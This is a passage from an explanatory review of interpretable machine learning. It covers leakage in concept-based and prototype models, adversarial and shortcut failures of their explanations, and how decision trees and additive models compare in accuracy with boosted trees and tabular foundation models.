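This surplus information is an example of leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two kinds using mutual information. The entropy H(A) is the uncertainty about A, in bits, and the mutual information I(A;B) is the amount by which knowing B reduces it. Let cᵢ be the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ the model's coordinate for it, and y the answer. Concepts-task leakage occurs when

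$$I(\hat c_i; y) > I(c_i; y),$$

so that the coordinate says more about the answer than the concept does. Interconcept leakage occurs when

$$I(\hat c_i; \hat c_j) > I(c_i; c_j),$$

so that two coordinates say more about each other than the two concepts do. The comparison with the true concepts matters because real concepts are often related. Bone spurs do predict narrowed joints, and a coordinate that reflects this relationship accurately is not leaking.

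Their smallest example has two yes-or-no concepts, and the answer, y = c₁ OR c₂, is "yes" if either is present. Suppose each concept is present half the time, independently of the other. The table shows what the first coordinate might contain. The soft values are made up for illustration.

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Answer | Hard value of coordinate 1 | Soft value of coordinate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
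| absent | absent | no | 0 | 0.1 |
| absent | present | yes | 0 | 0.4 |
| present | absent | yes | 1 | 0.9 |
| present | present | yes | 1 | 0.9 |

A reader who treats anything above 0.5 as "present" reads concept 1 correctly in every row of either column. The hard value provides 0.31 bits about the answer, the same as concept 1 itself. The soft value provides 0.81 bits, which removes all uncertainty about the answer, because the answer is "no" exactly when the coordinate is 0.1. The soft value also provides 0.5 bits about concept 2, although the true concepts provide no information about each other.

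A head can therefore answer correctly by checking whether coordinate 1 exceeds 0.25 and ignoring coordinate 2. Correcting concept 2 by hand then has no effect, and correcting concept 1 can even make the answer wrong. When only concept 2 is present, coordinate 1 is 0.4, so setting it to 0 to mark concept 1 as absent changes a correct "yes" to an incorrect "no".

Parisini and colleagues trained networks on a task of this form, in which the encoder had to infer the two concepts from seven input numbers. They compared one hard model with two soft ones. In the hard model, the encoder and head trained independently and the head received only zeros and ones. In the soft models, the two parts trained jointly and the head received probabilities. The hard model's predicted probabilities for concept 1, before rounding, clustered near 0 and 1, apart from a small peak near 0.5 for uncertain cases. In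 the soft model with a concept-loss weight λ of 1, the probabilities for concept 1 also varied with concept 2 and with the answer. In the soft model with λ at 0.01, their distribution looked more like the distribution of the answer than that of concept 1.

Concept accuracy was almost the same for the hard model and the soft model with λ = 1, so it did not reveal the leakage, but interventions did. As the team replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the hard model's accuracy rose steadily, and the models with more leakage did worse.

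Parisini and colleagues say that a hard model cannot leak, by definition. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Mahinpei and colleagues that found some leakage even with hard concepts, though less than with soft ones. A zero or one cannot express the encoder's uncertainty, but the encoder's mistakes can still follow a pattern. If it wrongly reports a bone spur mainly in severely damaged knees, its errors carry information about the grade. Independent training removes the incentive to make such mistakes but does not rule them out.

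### Measuring it

To compare models, Parisini and colleagues turned the two definitions into scores between 0 and 1. The concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

and the interconcept leakage score for concepts i and j is

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ N(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\big),$$

where N(A,B) is the mutual information I(A;B) divided by the square root of H(A) times H(B).

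In the table above, the soft coordinate has a CTL of 0.62. Its ICL is 0.41 if the second coordinate is hard.

The team tested the scores on three synthetic datasets, each in two versions, and two datasets of real photographs (birds and skin lesions). Accuracy alone did not distinguish two soft models trained on Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn objects, because both predicted the concepts and the answer with 100% accuracy. But when the team gave each head the true value of every concept, the model with λ = 0.1 stayed at 100% and the model with λ = 0.01 fell to about 33%. The leakage scores clearly separated the two models.

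Across all eight versions of the data, the correlation with the accuracy lost under full intervention ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. The Oracle Impurity Score, an older measure that trains extra networks to predict each concept from the other concepts' coordinates, did worse on most of the datasets. Its correlation was −0.06 on skin lesions, and it gave hard models substantial scores even though they should score near zero. These correlations support the new scores only as predictors of damage to interventions. Parisini and colleagues call interventions a coarse test, since a model can respond well to them and still leak.

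Makonnen and colleagues use a single measure for the whole embedding:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

This is the information about the answer that the coordinates add to what all the true concepts provide together. One classifier predicts y from c, a second predicts it from both c and ĉ, and the estimated leakage is how much better the second one predicts y. The measure can disagree with CTL. In the OR example, the two concepts determine the answer, so H(y|c) is zero and the measured leakage is also zero, even though the answer can be predicted from coordinate 1 alone. The measure detects information missing from the concept set, whereas CTL also detects information that has moved to the wrong coordinate.

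Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on synthetic data with 30 known levels of leakage and either 50 or 200 concepts. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell, but they depended heavily on the choice of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests, another tree method, often gave negative estimates, although true leakage cannot be negative. Errors in the classifiers' predicted probabilities also distort the estimates, and the team applied only a basic correction. In a preliminary test on soft joint models, estimated leakage fell as λ rose, as expected. They have not tested the measure on real data, where the true leakage is unknown, so its absolute values deserve little trust.

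### Why models leak

A small λ is the simplest cause of leakage, but raising λ does not remove leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues found that as λ increased, leakage in soft models levelled off at a minimum above zero. When λ was above about 10, some models learned the task poorly, and in others leakage rose again. The minimum was higher for models that pass unbounded scores to the head than for models that pass probabilities, because unbounded scores leave more room for extra information.

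A missing concept also tends to increase leakage. Models trained with some concepts removed leaked more than models trained with the complete set in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered all five datasets at three values of λ.

A readable head can also make the concepts less readable. A linear head adds up weighted concepts, so it cannot represent a rule such as "a spur counts only if the joint has also narrowed". In joint training, the encoder can compensate by computing the combination itself and storing it in a concept's coordinate. Parisini and colleagues changed three synthetic tasks so that a linear head could no longer solve them from the true concepts. On one of them, the best linear accuracy fell from 100% to 69%. Leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons, and a high λ was usually not enough to prevent it.

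The concept embedding model, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022, leaks by design. It gives each concept two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and the head receives a mixture of them weighted by the concept's predicted probability. The encoder computes both vectors from the image, so they can hold much more information than whether the concept is present. Removing up to 90% of the bird concepts leaves the accuracy of these models almost unchanged, which suggests that the named concepts contribute little to it. A higher λ reduces leakage between concepts in ordinary bottleneck models, but in concept embedding models the vectors held more information about other concepts as λ rose.

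Parisini and colleagues recommend training several heads on the true concepts, starting with a linear head, before building a model. If even a flexible head does poorly, the concept set is incomplete. If no further concepts are available, they conclude that the task is unsuitable for a concept-based approach with that data.

### Penalising the surplus

Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards a coordinate for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for encoding other information. In principle, a coordinate could encode the whole image and still predict its concept, so the layer's small number of coordinates does not limit the information it carries.

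Their penalty defines the minimal concept bottleneck model. It is a third loss term that minimises I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information that coordinate j holds about the image once concept j is known. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to penalising the squared distance between the coordinate and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Two images with the same concept value have the same target, so in the OR example the difference between 0.1 and 0.4 would incur a penalty, because concept 1 is absent in both cases. The fixed targets also provide the values to enter during an intervention, for which Koh and colleagues had to use percentiles of the training scores.

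The team tested the remedy by withholding some attributes from the concept set and measuring how much the embedding reduced uncertainty about them beyond what the true concepts explained. The table gives the average reduction for task-relevant attributes, as a percentage of the original uncertainty.

| Dataset | Unconstrained network | Concept bottleneck | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
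| Shapes3D | 45.5 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

On Shapes3D, an ordinary bottleneck removed more than half of this information. On the other datasets it removed a fifth or less, and on birds it removed none. The Shapes3D task was to name an object's shape, but the bottleneck's embedding also reduced uncertainty about the object's orientation by 20.6%, even though orientation was useless for the task. Every version of the penalty reduced that figure to zero.

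The remedy worked completely on simple generated scenes but only partly on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty removed about a twentieth of the leaked information, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that full removal remains difficult on varied images. Concept accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8% on birds. Task accuracy can fall much further when the withheld attributes matter to the task, and on Shapes3D it fell from 100% to 30.1%. Almudévar and colleagues regard this fall as a sign of success, because the earlier accuracy depended on information that the concepts do not contain.

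Interventions also became more reliable. In ordinary bottleneck models, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error. Models with a weak or medium penalty gave the best results when users corrected only some of the concepts.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga considers incomplete concept sets normal and does not count a large loss of accuracy as a success. The aim should be to control where the extra information goes and to keep the model responsive when a person corrects a concept.

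Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose that each concept's representation consists of a part that an intervention changes and a residual part that it leaves alone, and let R be all the residual parts together. The first condition, sufficiency, is

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C),$$

which means that the residual holds everything about the answer that the image shows and the concepts miss. The second, localization, requires the information that a concept provides about the answer to sit in the part that interventions change. Otherwise a correction would leave the old value of the concept at work somewhere else.

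The extra loss term described earlier, which is the task loss with every concept set to its true value, encourages sufficiency. If interventions separate the concepts cleanly from the residual, and the head is flexible enough, the lowest achievable value of this loss is

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so minimising the loss maximises the information in the residual. In the earlier example of reptiles without a concept for scales, H(Y|C) is 0.49 bits, so the loss reaches zero only when the residual supplies all 0.49 bits.

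This proves sufficiency but assumes localization, which Espinosa Zarlenga supports with a hypothesis about how networks learn. During training, the head keeps receiving correct concept values in the same places. Using them there is simpler than having the encoder store a second copy elsewhere, and networks tend to learn simpler solutions first.

One experiment supports the hypothesis directly. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary bird network with no concept loss and arbitrarily assigned 22 of its units to 22 concepts. The only concept-related training came from the extra loss term, which set those units to the true values. Afterwards, correcting the units improved the network's accuracy. The units also began to predict their concepts, with an average ROC-AUC of 81%. ROC-AUC is the chance that a unit scores a random image with the concept above a random image without it, so guessing would give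 50%.

The bird model with a 500-coordinate side channel, trained with the same loss term, started at 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for the independently trained bottleneck model. After several corrections, the side-channel model was more accurate than the bottleneck model with all 22 concepts corrected.

Both heads were linear, so Espinosa Zarlenga could also compare their weights by listing, for each species, the five coordinates with the largest weights in each model. The side-channel model's list shared 4.31 coordinates on average with the bottleneck's, close to the 4.45 shared by two bottleneck models that differed only in their random starting points. Without the extra loss term, the side-channel model shared 2.01 with the bottleneck.

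Results on other datasets were similar, with some limits. In some models, correcting a concept overwrites the number that carries the leaked information. On animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts, these models started more accurate than the independent bottleneck but lost accuracy as concepts were corrected. On a scene dataset with 717 classes and about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga tested another safeguard against memorisation, switching off a random 75% of the side channel at each training step.

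These experiments refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful interventions. Parisini and colleagues had already questioned how much we can conclude from a good response to interventions, at least for concept embedding models. Training these models includes interventions, so the encoder can learn to put more information about the answer into whichever vector a correct intervention will select. Accuracy then rises after a correction partly because the selected vector contains more of that information, rather than because the head uses the concept. They found this effect on the birds and on one synthetic dataset but not on three others. It cannot arise in the same form in the side-channel model, where an intervention only sets a number to zero or one.

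Whether a leaky model is as interpretable as a bottleneck is harder to settle. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that someone who inspects a leaky model's concept scores may not be able to fully reconstruct its reasoning, but replies that this limitation affects every model with an incomplete concept set, leaky or not, and that a partial explanation is still useful.

That reply combines two questions: why a bird belongs to its species, and why the model gave its answer. An incomplete set of concepts can't fully explain the first. But if a hard bottleneck has a readable head, a person can still reconstruct why the model gave its answer, even when the answer is wrong. The side-channel model does not allow this. The overlap in the five largest weights shows that its head weights the named concepts much as the bottleneck does, but the 26-point gain in accuracy indicates that the 500 smaller contributions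 add up. Which model to choose depends on whether readers need an accurate model they can correct or one whose predictions they can recompute from the concepts.

Leaked information may include accidental cues, such as the hospital an image came from, and these cues can become unreliable when conditions change. Espinosa Zarlenga also leaves this safety concern open, accepting it as legitimate but treating it as a general problem of neural networks.

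### When similar patches do not look similar

Prototype networks identify each coordinate by a picture, so the reader has to judge what the picture and the new image have in common. Chen and colleagues, who introduced ProtoPNet, reported that the patches closest to each prototype generally showed the same thing, such as the head of a black-footed albatross or the yellow stripe on a golden-winged warbler's wing. This suggests that patches the network scores as similar also look similar to a person.

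In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that the explanation works only if patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and patches that look similar to people get similar scores. They tested each condition on ProtoPNets trained on the bird photographs.

For the first direction, they added noise too faint for people to notice, computed to move a prototype's best match to a different place. In one example, the network had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. With the noise added, it matched the prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score, and still named the species correctly. On 200 correctly classified photographs, they moved the match for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes in 99.5% of cases with one encoder and 93% with another.

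Training on deliberately perturbed images reduced these rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. Noise like this does not occur by accident, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often explanations go wrong in ordinary use.

The test of the second direction is more realistic. JPEG compression leaves traces that people can barely see. The team compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species and left the rest unchanged. The resulting networks classified 80% to 82% of test photographs correctly when the same species were compressed, but only 45% to 50% when no photographs were. Similarity scores also fell sharply when the team removed the compression, though the pictures looked the same. The networks had used the traces to tell species apart, while their explanations showed matching heads and wings.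 A similar fault could arise in medicine if one hospital treated most of the severe cases and stored its films in a different format from other hospitals.

Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, mostly solved this problem. Accuracy was then 75% to 78% with or without compression, and the scores became steadier but not fully stable. However, the developer has to know about the irrelevant cue in advance to use this fix, and the prototypes do not reveal it.

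Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, show that the pictures may constrain the network very little. They took ProtoViT, a more recent prototype network, and replaced its bird prototypes with the closest-matching patches from photographs of cars. The best of three versions still classified 85.7% of birds correctly, compared with 87.2% before, although the smallest version lost almost 7 percentage points. The altered networks might match a bird's eye to a headlight, or a black wing to a black car door. Such pairs can look reasonable side by side. Baniecki and Biecek attribute this to confirmation bias, in which people look for a resemblance and find one, whether or not the network used it. They argue that the same bias operates when the prototypes do show birds, but then nothing looks odd enough to make people check.

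They also found that someone who tampers with the training of a prototype network for medical images can make it give wrong diagnoses while its explanations still look normal. They expect labelled concepts to be harder to manipulate in these ways, because training ties each coordinate to a label that a reader can compare with the image. A radiologist who sees "bone spur: present" can look for the spur, but a highlighted patch comes with no description of what it is supposed to show. They did not test this on concept bottleneck models.

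## How are fully interpretable models built, and how accurate are they on tabular data?

Each column in a table of patients or loans already has a meaning, so a model can use the columns directly, without a hidden encoder. The designer then has to choose a kind of function that people can follow all the way from the columns to the answer.

Rudin and colleagues suggest decision trees and rule lists for categorical variables that combine in complicated ways, such as sex, high blood pressure and past strokes. Scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number points, are small enough for doctors and court staff to memorise. Rudin and colleagues also suggest generalized additive models, which add up one curve per column, for continuous measurements such as those in large sets of medical records.

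### Growing a tree one split at a time

The best-known way to build a decision tree is CART, an algorithm from 1984. It starts with all the training examples in one group and looks for the yes-or-no test that best separates the classes. It usually measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity,

$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the group that belongs to class k. The impurity is 0 if the whole group belongs to one class and 0.5 if two classes are equally common.

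Suppose 40 of 100 borrowers defaulted on a loan and 60 repaid it. The impurity is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. The table compares two tests that could split the group.

| Test | Answer | Defaulted | Repaid | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment before? | yes | 30 | 10 | 0.375 |
| | no | 10 | 50 | 0.278 |
| Income below 30,000? | yes | 28 | 22 | 0.493 |
| | no | 12 | 38 | 0.365 |

CART weights each impurity by the size of its group. The payment test gives 0.4 × 0.375 + 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.317, and the income test gives 0.5 × 0.493 + 0.5 × 0.365 = 0.429. CART splits on missed payments because that test gives the lower impurity. It then repeats the search within each new group, and stops when a group contains only one class or the tree reaches a size limit. For a numerical column such as income, it tries every threshold between neighbouring values. Sorting the column first makes this fast,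 even with many rows.

CART never goes back to change a split, so an early choice can make the final tree much less accurate than it could have been. Suppose a drug works only for patients who have exactly one of two gene variants, and that 100 patients are evenly divided among the four possible combinations. The drug then works for half of the patients with either variant and half of those without it, so splitting on either one leaves the impurity at 0.5. Suppose also that a blood test predicts the outcome correctly for 60% of patients in every combination. Splitting on the test reduces the impurity to 0.48, so CART chooses it first. If the tree is limited to two levels of tests, it is then correct for only 60 patients, while a tree that tests both variants would be correct for all 100.

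### Searching for the best small tree

An optimal-tree algorithm looks for the tree with the fewest errors among all trees of a given size, or for the best balance between errors and number of leaves. This is difficult because there are so many possible trees. With 50 yes-or-no columns, a full tree with three levels has seven tests, each of which can use any of the 50 columns, so there are 50⁷, or about 780 billion, candidates.

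In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) explain how dynamic programming reduces the work. Once the first test is fixed, the best subtree for the patients who answer "yes" does not depend on the subtree for those who answer "no". Let E(D, d) be the smallest number of errors on a set of examples D with at most d levels of tests. Then

$$E(D,d) = \min\Big\{\text{errors with one answer for all of } D,\ \ \min_j \big[E(D_{j=\text{yes}}, d-1) + E(D_{j=\text{no}}, d-1)\big]\Big\},$$

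where j runs over the columns. Because the two sides are separate problems, the algorithm has to compare only about 4 × 50³, or 500,000, candidate tests at the lowest level. It can also store its results, since testing for smoking and then for diabetes leaves the same patients as testing in the opposite order. A further saving comes from lower bounds, which prove that some groups of trees cannot contain the best one, so the algorithm can skip them.

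Finding the best tree is still NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and the work grows exponentially with depth. Continuous columns add more work because an algorithm must treat every possible threshold as a separate yes-or-no column to guarantee the best tree. A column with 1,000 different incomes becomes 999 columns. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues put the limit for a run of about 10 minutes at thousands of rows and tens of yes-or-no columns. By 2024, van der Linden and colleagues could use a newer algorithm on tables with hundreds of thousands of rows.

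GOSDT, an algorithm for optimal sparse trees, can find trees that are both smaller and more accurate than those built by CART. On Monk 2, a classic test dataset, Rudin and colleagues show a CART tree with 16 leaves that classifies 69.4% of the test examples correctly and a GOSDT tree with 9 leaves that classifies 73.2% correctly.

Van der Linden and colleagues compared optimal trees with greedily built ones on 109 real datasets and found that the optimal trees were smaller and more accurate on average. They also corrected an earlier claim that optimal trees are 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than CART's, which holds only when both have the same depth limit. Without a limit, and with enough data, CART can match or exceed the optimal tree's accuracy, but it needs a much larger tree. The main benefit of exact search is therefore a tree that people can read. The researchers found no support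 for the concern that optimal trees fit noise in the training data more readily, provided that the user tunes their size.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, obtained a slightly different result on 79 datasets with two classes. GOSDT's trees were much smaller than ordinary ones, but they predicted slightly less well and took about 100 times as long to train. The choice of metric may explain part of the difference, because the paper used the F1 score, which rewards finding members of the positive class, whereas optimal-tree algorithms usually maximise accuracy.

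### Adding up one curve per column

A generalized additive model, or GAM, has the form

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p).$$

Each f is a curve that turns the value of one column into a contribution, and β₀ is a baseline. The link function g sets the scale on which the contributions add up. For a numerical answer, g usually leaves the value unchanged. For a yes-or-no answer, it is usually the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". If the baseline is −2.0, an age of 70 adds 0.9 and a blood pressure of 150 adds 0.4, the total is −0.7, or a 33% probability of "yes".

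The curves are easy to read because the model has no interactions, which are effects of one column that depend on the value of another. Lowering a patient's blood pressure from 150 to 130 changes the total by the same amount whatever the patient's age, so one plot shows the full effect of blood pressure on the total. With interactions, the reader would need a separate plot for every age, and perhaps for every combination of age, weight and sex.

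Whether a dataset has interactions can depend on the scale of the outcome. *Decision trees compensate for model misspecification* (Panton, Leech and Aitchison, 2023) gives the example of a gem that costs \$100 if it is small and red, \$300 if large and red, \$200 if small and blue, and \$600 if large and blue. No additive model of the price fits all four prices. With equal numbers of each gem, the best one is off by \$50 on every gem. But blue gems cost twice as much as red ones and large gems three times as much as small ones, so an additive model of the logarithm of the price fits exactly.

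One way to learn the curves is boosting, which builds a sum of small trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. As Panton and colleagues point out, a tree with a single test uses only one column, so one can add up all the trees for that column and draw the total as one curve. Trees with three levels mix several columns, and nobody can follow a sum of 100 of them, which is a typical default number of trees in the program XGBoost. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, keeps the curves separate by cycling through the columns many times and making a small correction to one curve at a time.

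A neural additive model instead uses a small neural network for each curve. Its user can plot each network's output without knowing how the network works inside. Such a model can learn more complicated curves but still cannot represent interactions between columns, as Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) note in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*. In *Interpretable generalized additive neural networks*, Kraus, Tschernutter and colleagues (2023) present IGANN, which combines boosting with neural networks and trains through a series of linear regressions.

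Designers can add terms for chosen pairs of columns, such as age and blood pressure, and draw each as a heat map. EBMs normally include some of these terms. A table with 30 columns has 435 pairs, but pair terms improve accuracy when interactions matter, and the effect may be considerable. Kraus and colleagues reported that IGANN could outperform EBM. Billa and colleagues found that EBM was often better, and they attribute the difference to the lack of pair terms for EBM in the earlier experiment.

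### When do these models stop being readable?

Experiments have not established a single limit on the size of an interpretable tree, so researchers use rules of thumb. Billa and colleagues allowed their ordinary trees at most six levels, because deeper trees would usually have hundreds or thousands of nodes. A full tree with six levels has 63 tests and 64 leaves. Rudin and colleagues cite an estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, plus or minus two. By that standard, a full tree with three levels, which has seven tests, is about as much as a person can keep in mind without notes. Rudin and colleagues also warn that a smaller model is not always better, because people distrust very simple explanations of things they know to be complicated.

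A generalized additive model (GAM) becomes harder to read as the designer adds columns. Each curve stays as clear as before, but working out a prediction from 40 curves means reading all 40 and adding the results. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, describes GAMs as highly interpretable only if they are simple enough, and notes that problems with several classes are difficult even for fairly simple GAMs. With 20 columns and five classes, the model needs 100 curves. A rising curve for one class also does not guarantee that the class becomes more probable, because the scores of the other classes may rise faster.

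Billa and colleagues use Lipton's terms to class decision trees as simulatable, because a person can work through them, and EBMs and IGANN as decomposable, because a person can understand each part. Both count as "interpretable" in published comparisons, so the accuracy of an additive model with 40 curves is little evidence of how accurate a tree with eight leaves would be.

### The claim that accuracy need not suffer

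Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that more interpretable models must be less accurate, though many researchers assume this. Three years later, Rudin and colleagues wrote that there was no scientific evidence that interpretability generally reduces accuracy when a data-science project is considered as a whole. They accept that accuracy and sparsity almost always trade off, particularly in extremely small models, but they do not equate sparsity with interpretability.

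Their main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Its formula is secret and uses more than 130 inputs. Rudin compares it with a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data. The list predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
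- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. According to Rudin, the two are equally accurate.

The short list also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If people mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, while a form with three has a 3% chance. Anyone can also see what the rules leave out, such as the seriousness of the current crime, which neither model considers. Judges are supposed to consider it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know COMPAS ignores it.

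The example shows that COMPAS's extra inputs did not make it more accurate. COMPAS may not be the best black box for these data, but Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods also predict rearrest about as well as interpretable ones, across several definitions and types of crime. This is probably because age and criminal record contain most of the usable information in the available columns. Other datasets may contain more complicated patterns, so a general conclusion requires comparisons across many of them.

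Rudin and colleagues claim that interpretable models generally lose no accuracy even on static datasets, where the table and the measure of success are fixed and only the model changes. They say that most methods perform similarly on tabular data, and that logistic regression, a weighted sum on the log-odds scale, is often hard to beat. They suggest that many tables allow a large number of equally good models, some of them simple. They also claim that in a real project, understanding the model helps people improve the data, but benchmarks can test only the claim about static datasets.

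### Additive models against boosted trees

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites earlier work by Hand, who found that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. The remaining gap can still matter. For example, if guessing is right 50% of the time and a complex model is right 90% of the time, a simple model that achieves nine-tenths of the improvement over guessing is right 86% of the time.

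Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned all the models extensively, for a total of 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off". This conclusion does not extend to small trees, because the interpretable models were additive. Black boxes could also still be more accurate on average, since a strict trade-off would require them to be more accurate every time.

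*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test. The team examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent realistic prediction tasks. According to *Position* (2026), 30 of them have two classes, 8 have more than two, and 13 require predicting a number. The team ran most models with default settings and with 200 random settings, then scored the default version, the best version ("tuned") and a weighted combination of versions ("combined").

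The models were ranked by Elo rating, a system from chess. A model with a 400-point lead over another is expected to beat it on 91% of datasets. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, has 1,000 points with its default settings. The last column of the table gives the average percentage by which the error of the best method on each dataset was lower than that of the combined version.

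| Model | Default | Tuned | Combined | Best error lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM (additive) | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 | 14.9% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 | 9.1% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 | 7.6% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 | 6.4% |

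With default settings, EBM was level with LightGBM, close to XGBoost, and clearly behind only CatBoost among the boosted trees. Tuning raised LightGBM by 244 points but EBM by only 34, and tuned CatBoost would be expected to beat tuned EBM on about four datasets in five. A team that tunes every model carefully will therefore usually see a trade-off, though someone who tries each model once may see none with LightGBM or XGBoost.

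The differences in error are smaller than the ratings suggest. For two-class problems, TabArena defines the error as 1 minus the ROC-AUC. If the averages in the last column held exactly for a dataset where EBM had a ROC-AUC of 0.900, the best method would score about 0.914 and CatBoost about 0.907. A hospital might accept a score 0.007 lower than CatBoost's in exchange for curves that its doctors can check, but an online advertiser probably would not.

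The comparison was fair to EBM. Its developers supplied the range of settings, and the one-hour limit that stopped other models early did not stop EBM. The ratings may even slightly overstate how accurate a readable EBM is, because each entry averages the predictions of several separately trained EBMs. This average is still a single additive model when the target is a number, but in classification the averaged probabilities are not exactly additive on the log-odds scale, so one set of curves cannot reproduce them.

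Some version of EBM ranked first among all entries, including the black boxes, on 2 of the 51 datasets. But linear and logistic regression ranked below an untuned random forest, even after tuning and combination. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that logistic regression is often difficult to beat, at least for tables like these, with 500 to 250,000 training rows.

Results from separate papers are harder to combine. According to the insurance-pricing site Burning Cost (2026), the systematic review *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan et al., 2025) covers 143 papers and 430 datasets, and 76% to 97% of the variation in relative performance lies between papers. Papers differ in their data as well as their teams, so Burning Cost goes too far in concluding that the result depends mainly on which team ran the comparison. The variation is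 still a good reason to prefer benchmarks in which one team runs every model on the same tables.

### Single trees and short formulas

TabArena includes no single decision trees, so it does not measure how much accuracy one would lose by using a small tree. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods, including single trees, on 216 datasets (137 for regression and 79 for binary classification). They did not compare these methods with a black box, but their results show how much accuracy varies among interpretable models.

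On numerical answers, the models differed clearly in R², the share of the variation in the answer that a model explains. EBM ranked first, followed by a group made up of IGANN, symbolic regression (which searches for a short mathematical formula) and a regression on squares and products of the columns. Ordinary trees and simple linear models were in the lowest group. Choosing a small tree over an additive model is therefore likely to reduce accuracy noticeably on this kind of problem.

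A short formula may lose less accuracy. The difference in R² between EBM and symbolic regression was not statistically significant, although a formula of a few terms is much quicker to work through than a set of curves. Symbolic regression did especially well on small datasets and less well on large ones. Longer training did not help, and the formulas stayed very short even when the data could support longer ones. Billa and colleagues therefore attribute the weaker results on large datasets to their program's strong bias toward short formulas.

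On two-class problems, EBM had a slight advantage, naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic method) did poorly, and the scores of the other methods overlapped. Billa and colleagues could not reliably predict which method would perform best from a dataset's size, balance and other properties. A small tree may therefore do as well as an additive model on a given two-class dataset, but one has to train both to find out.

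### Tabular foundation models

Since TabArena's launch, the strongest competitors have increasingly been tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are large networks trained in advance on many other tables. The user gives the network a new table's labelled rows and the rows to predict, and it returns predictions without adjusting its weights. In the original TabArena results, TabPFNv2 led by a large margin on the 33 datasets it could handle, those with at most 10,000 training rows and 500 columns.

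In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN had an average score of 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.010 to 0.047. *TabTune* (2025) reports a similar advantage, with average accuracies of about 85% to 88% for foundation models and 83% to 86% for boosted trees.

The advantage does not hold on every dataset. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost on eight clinical tables. TabPFN-3 scored higher on diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885), though both differences were within the variation between runs. XGBoost scored higher by more than that variation on two databases of intensive-care patients, MIMIC (0.819 against 0.792) and eICU (0.792 against 0.759). The two models scored within 0.01 of each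 other on the other four tables.

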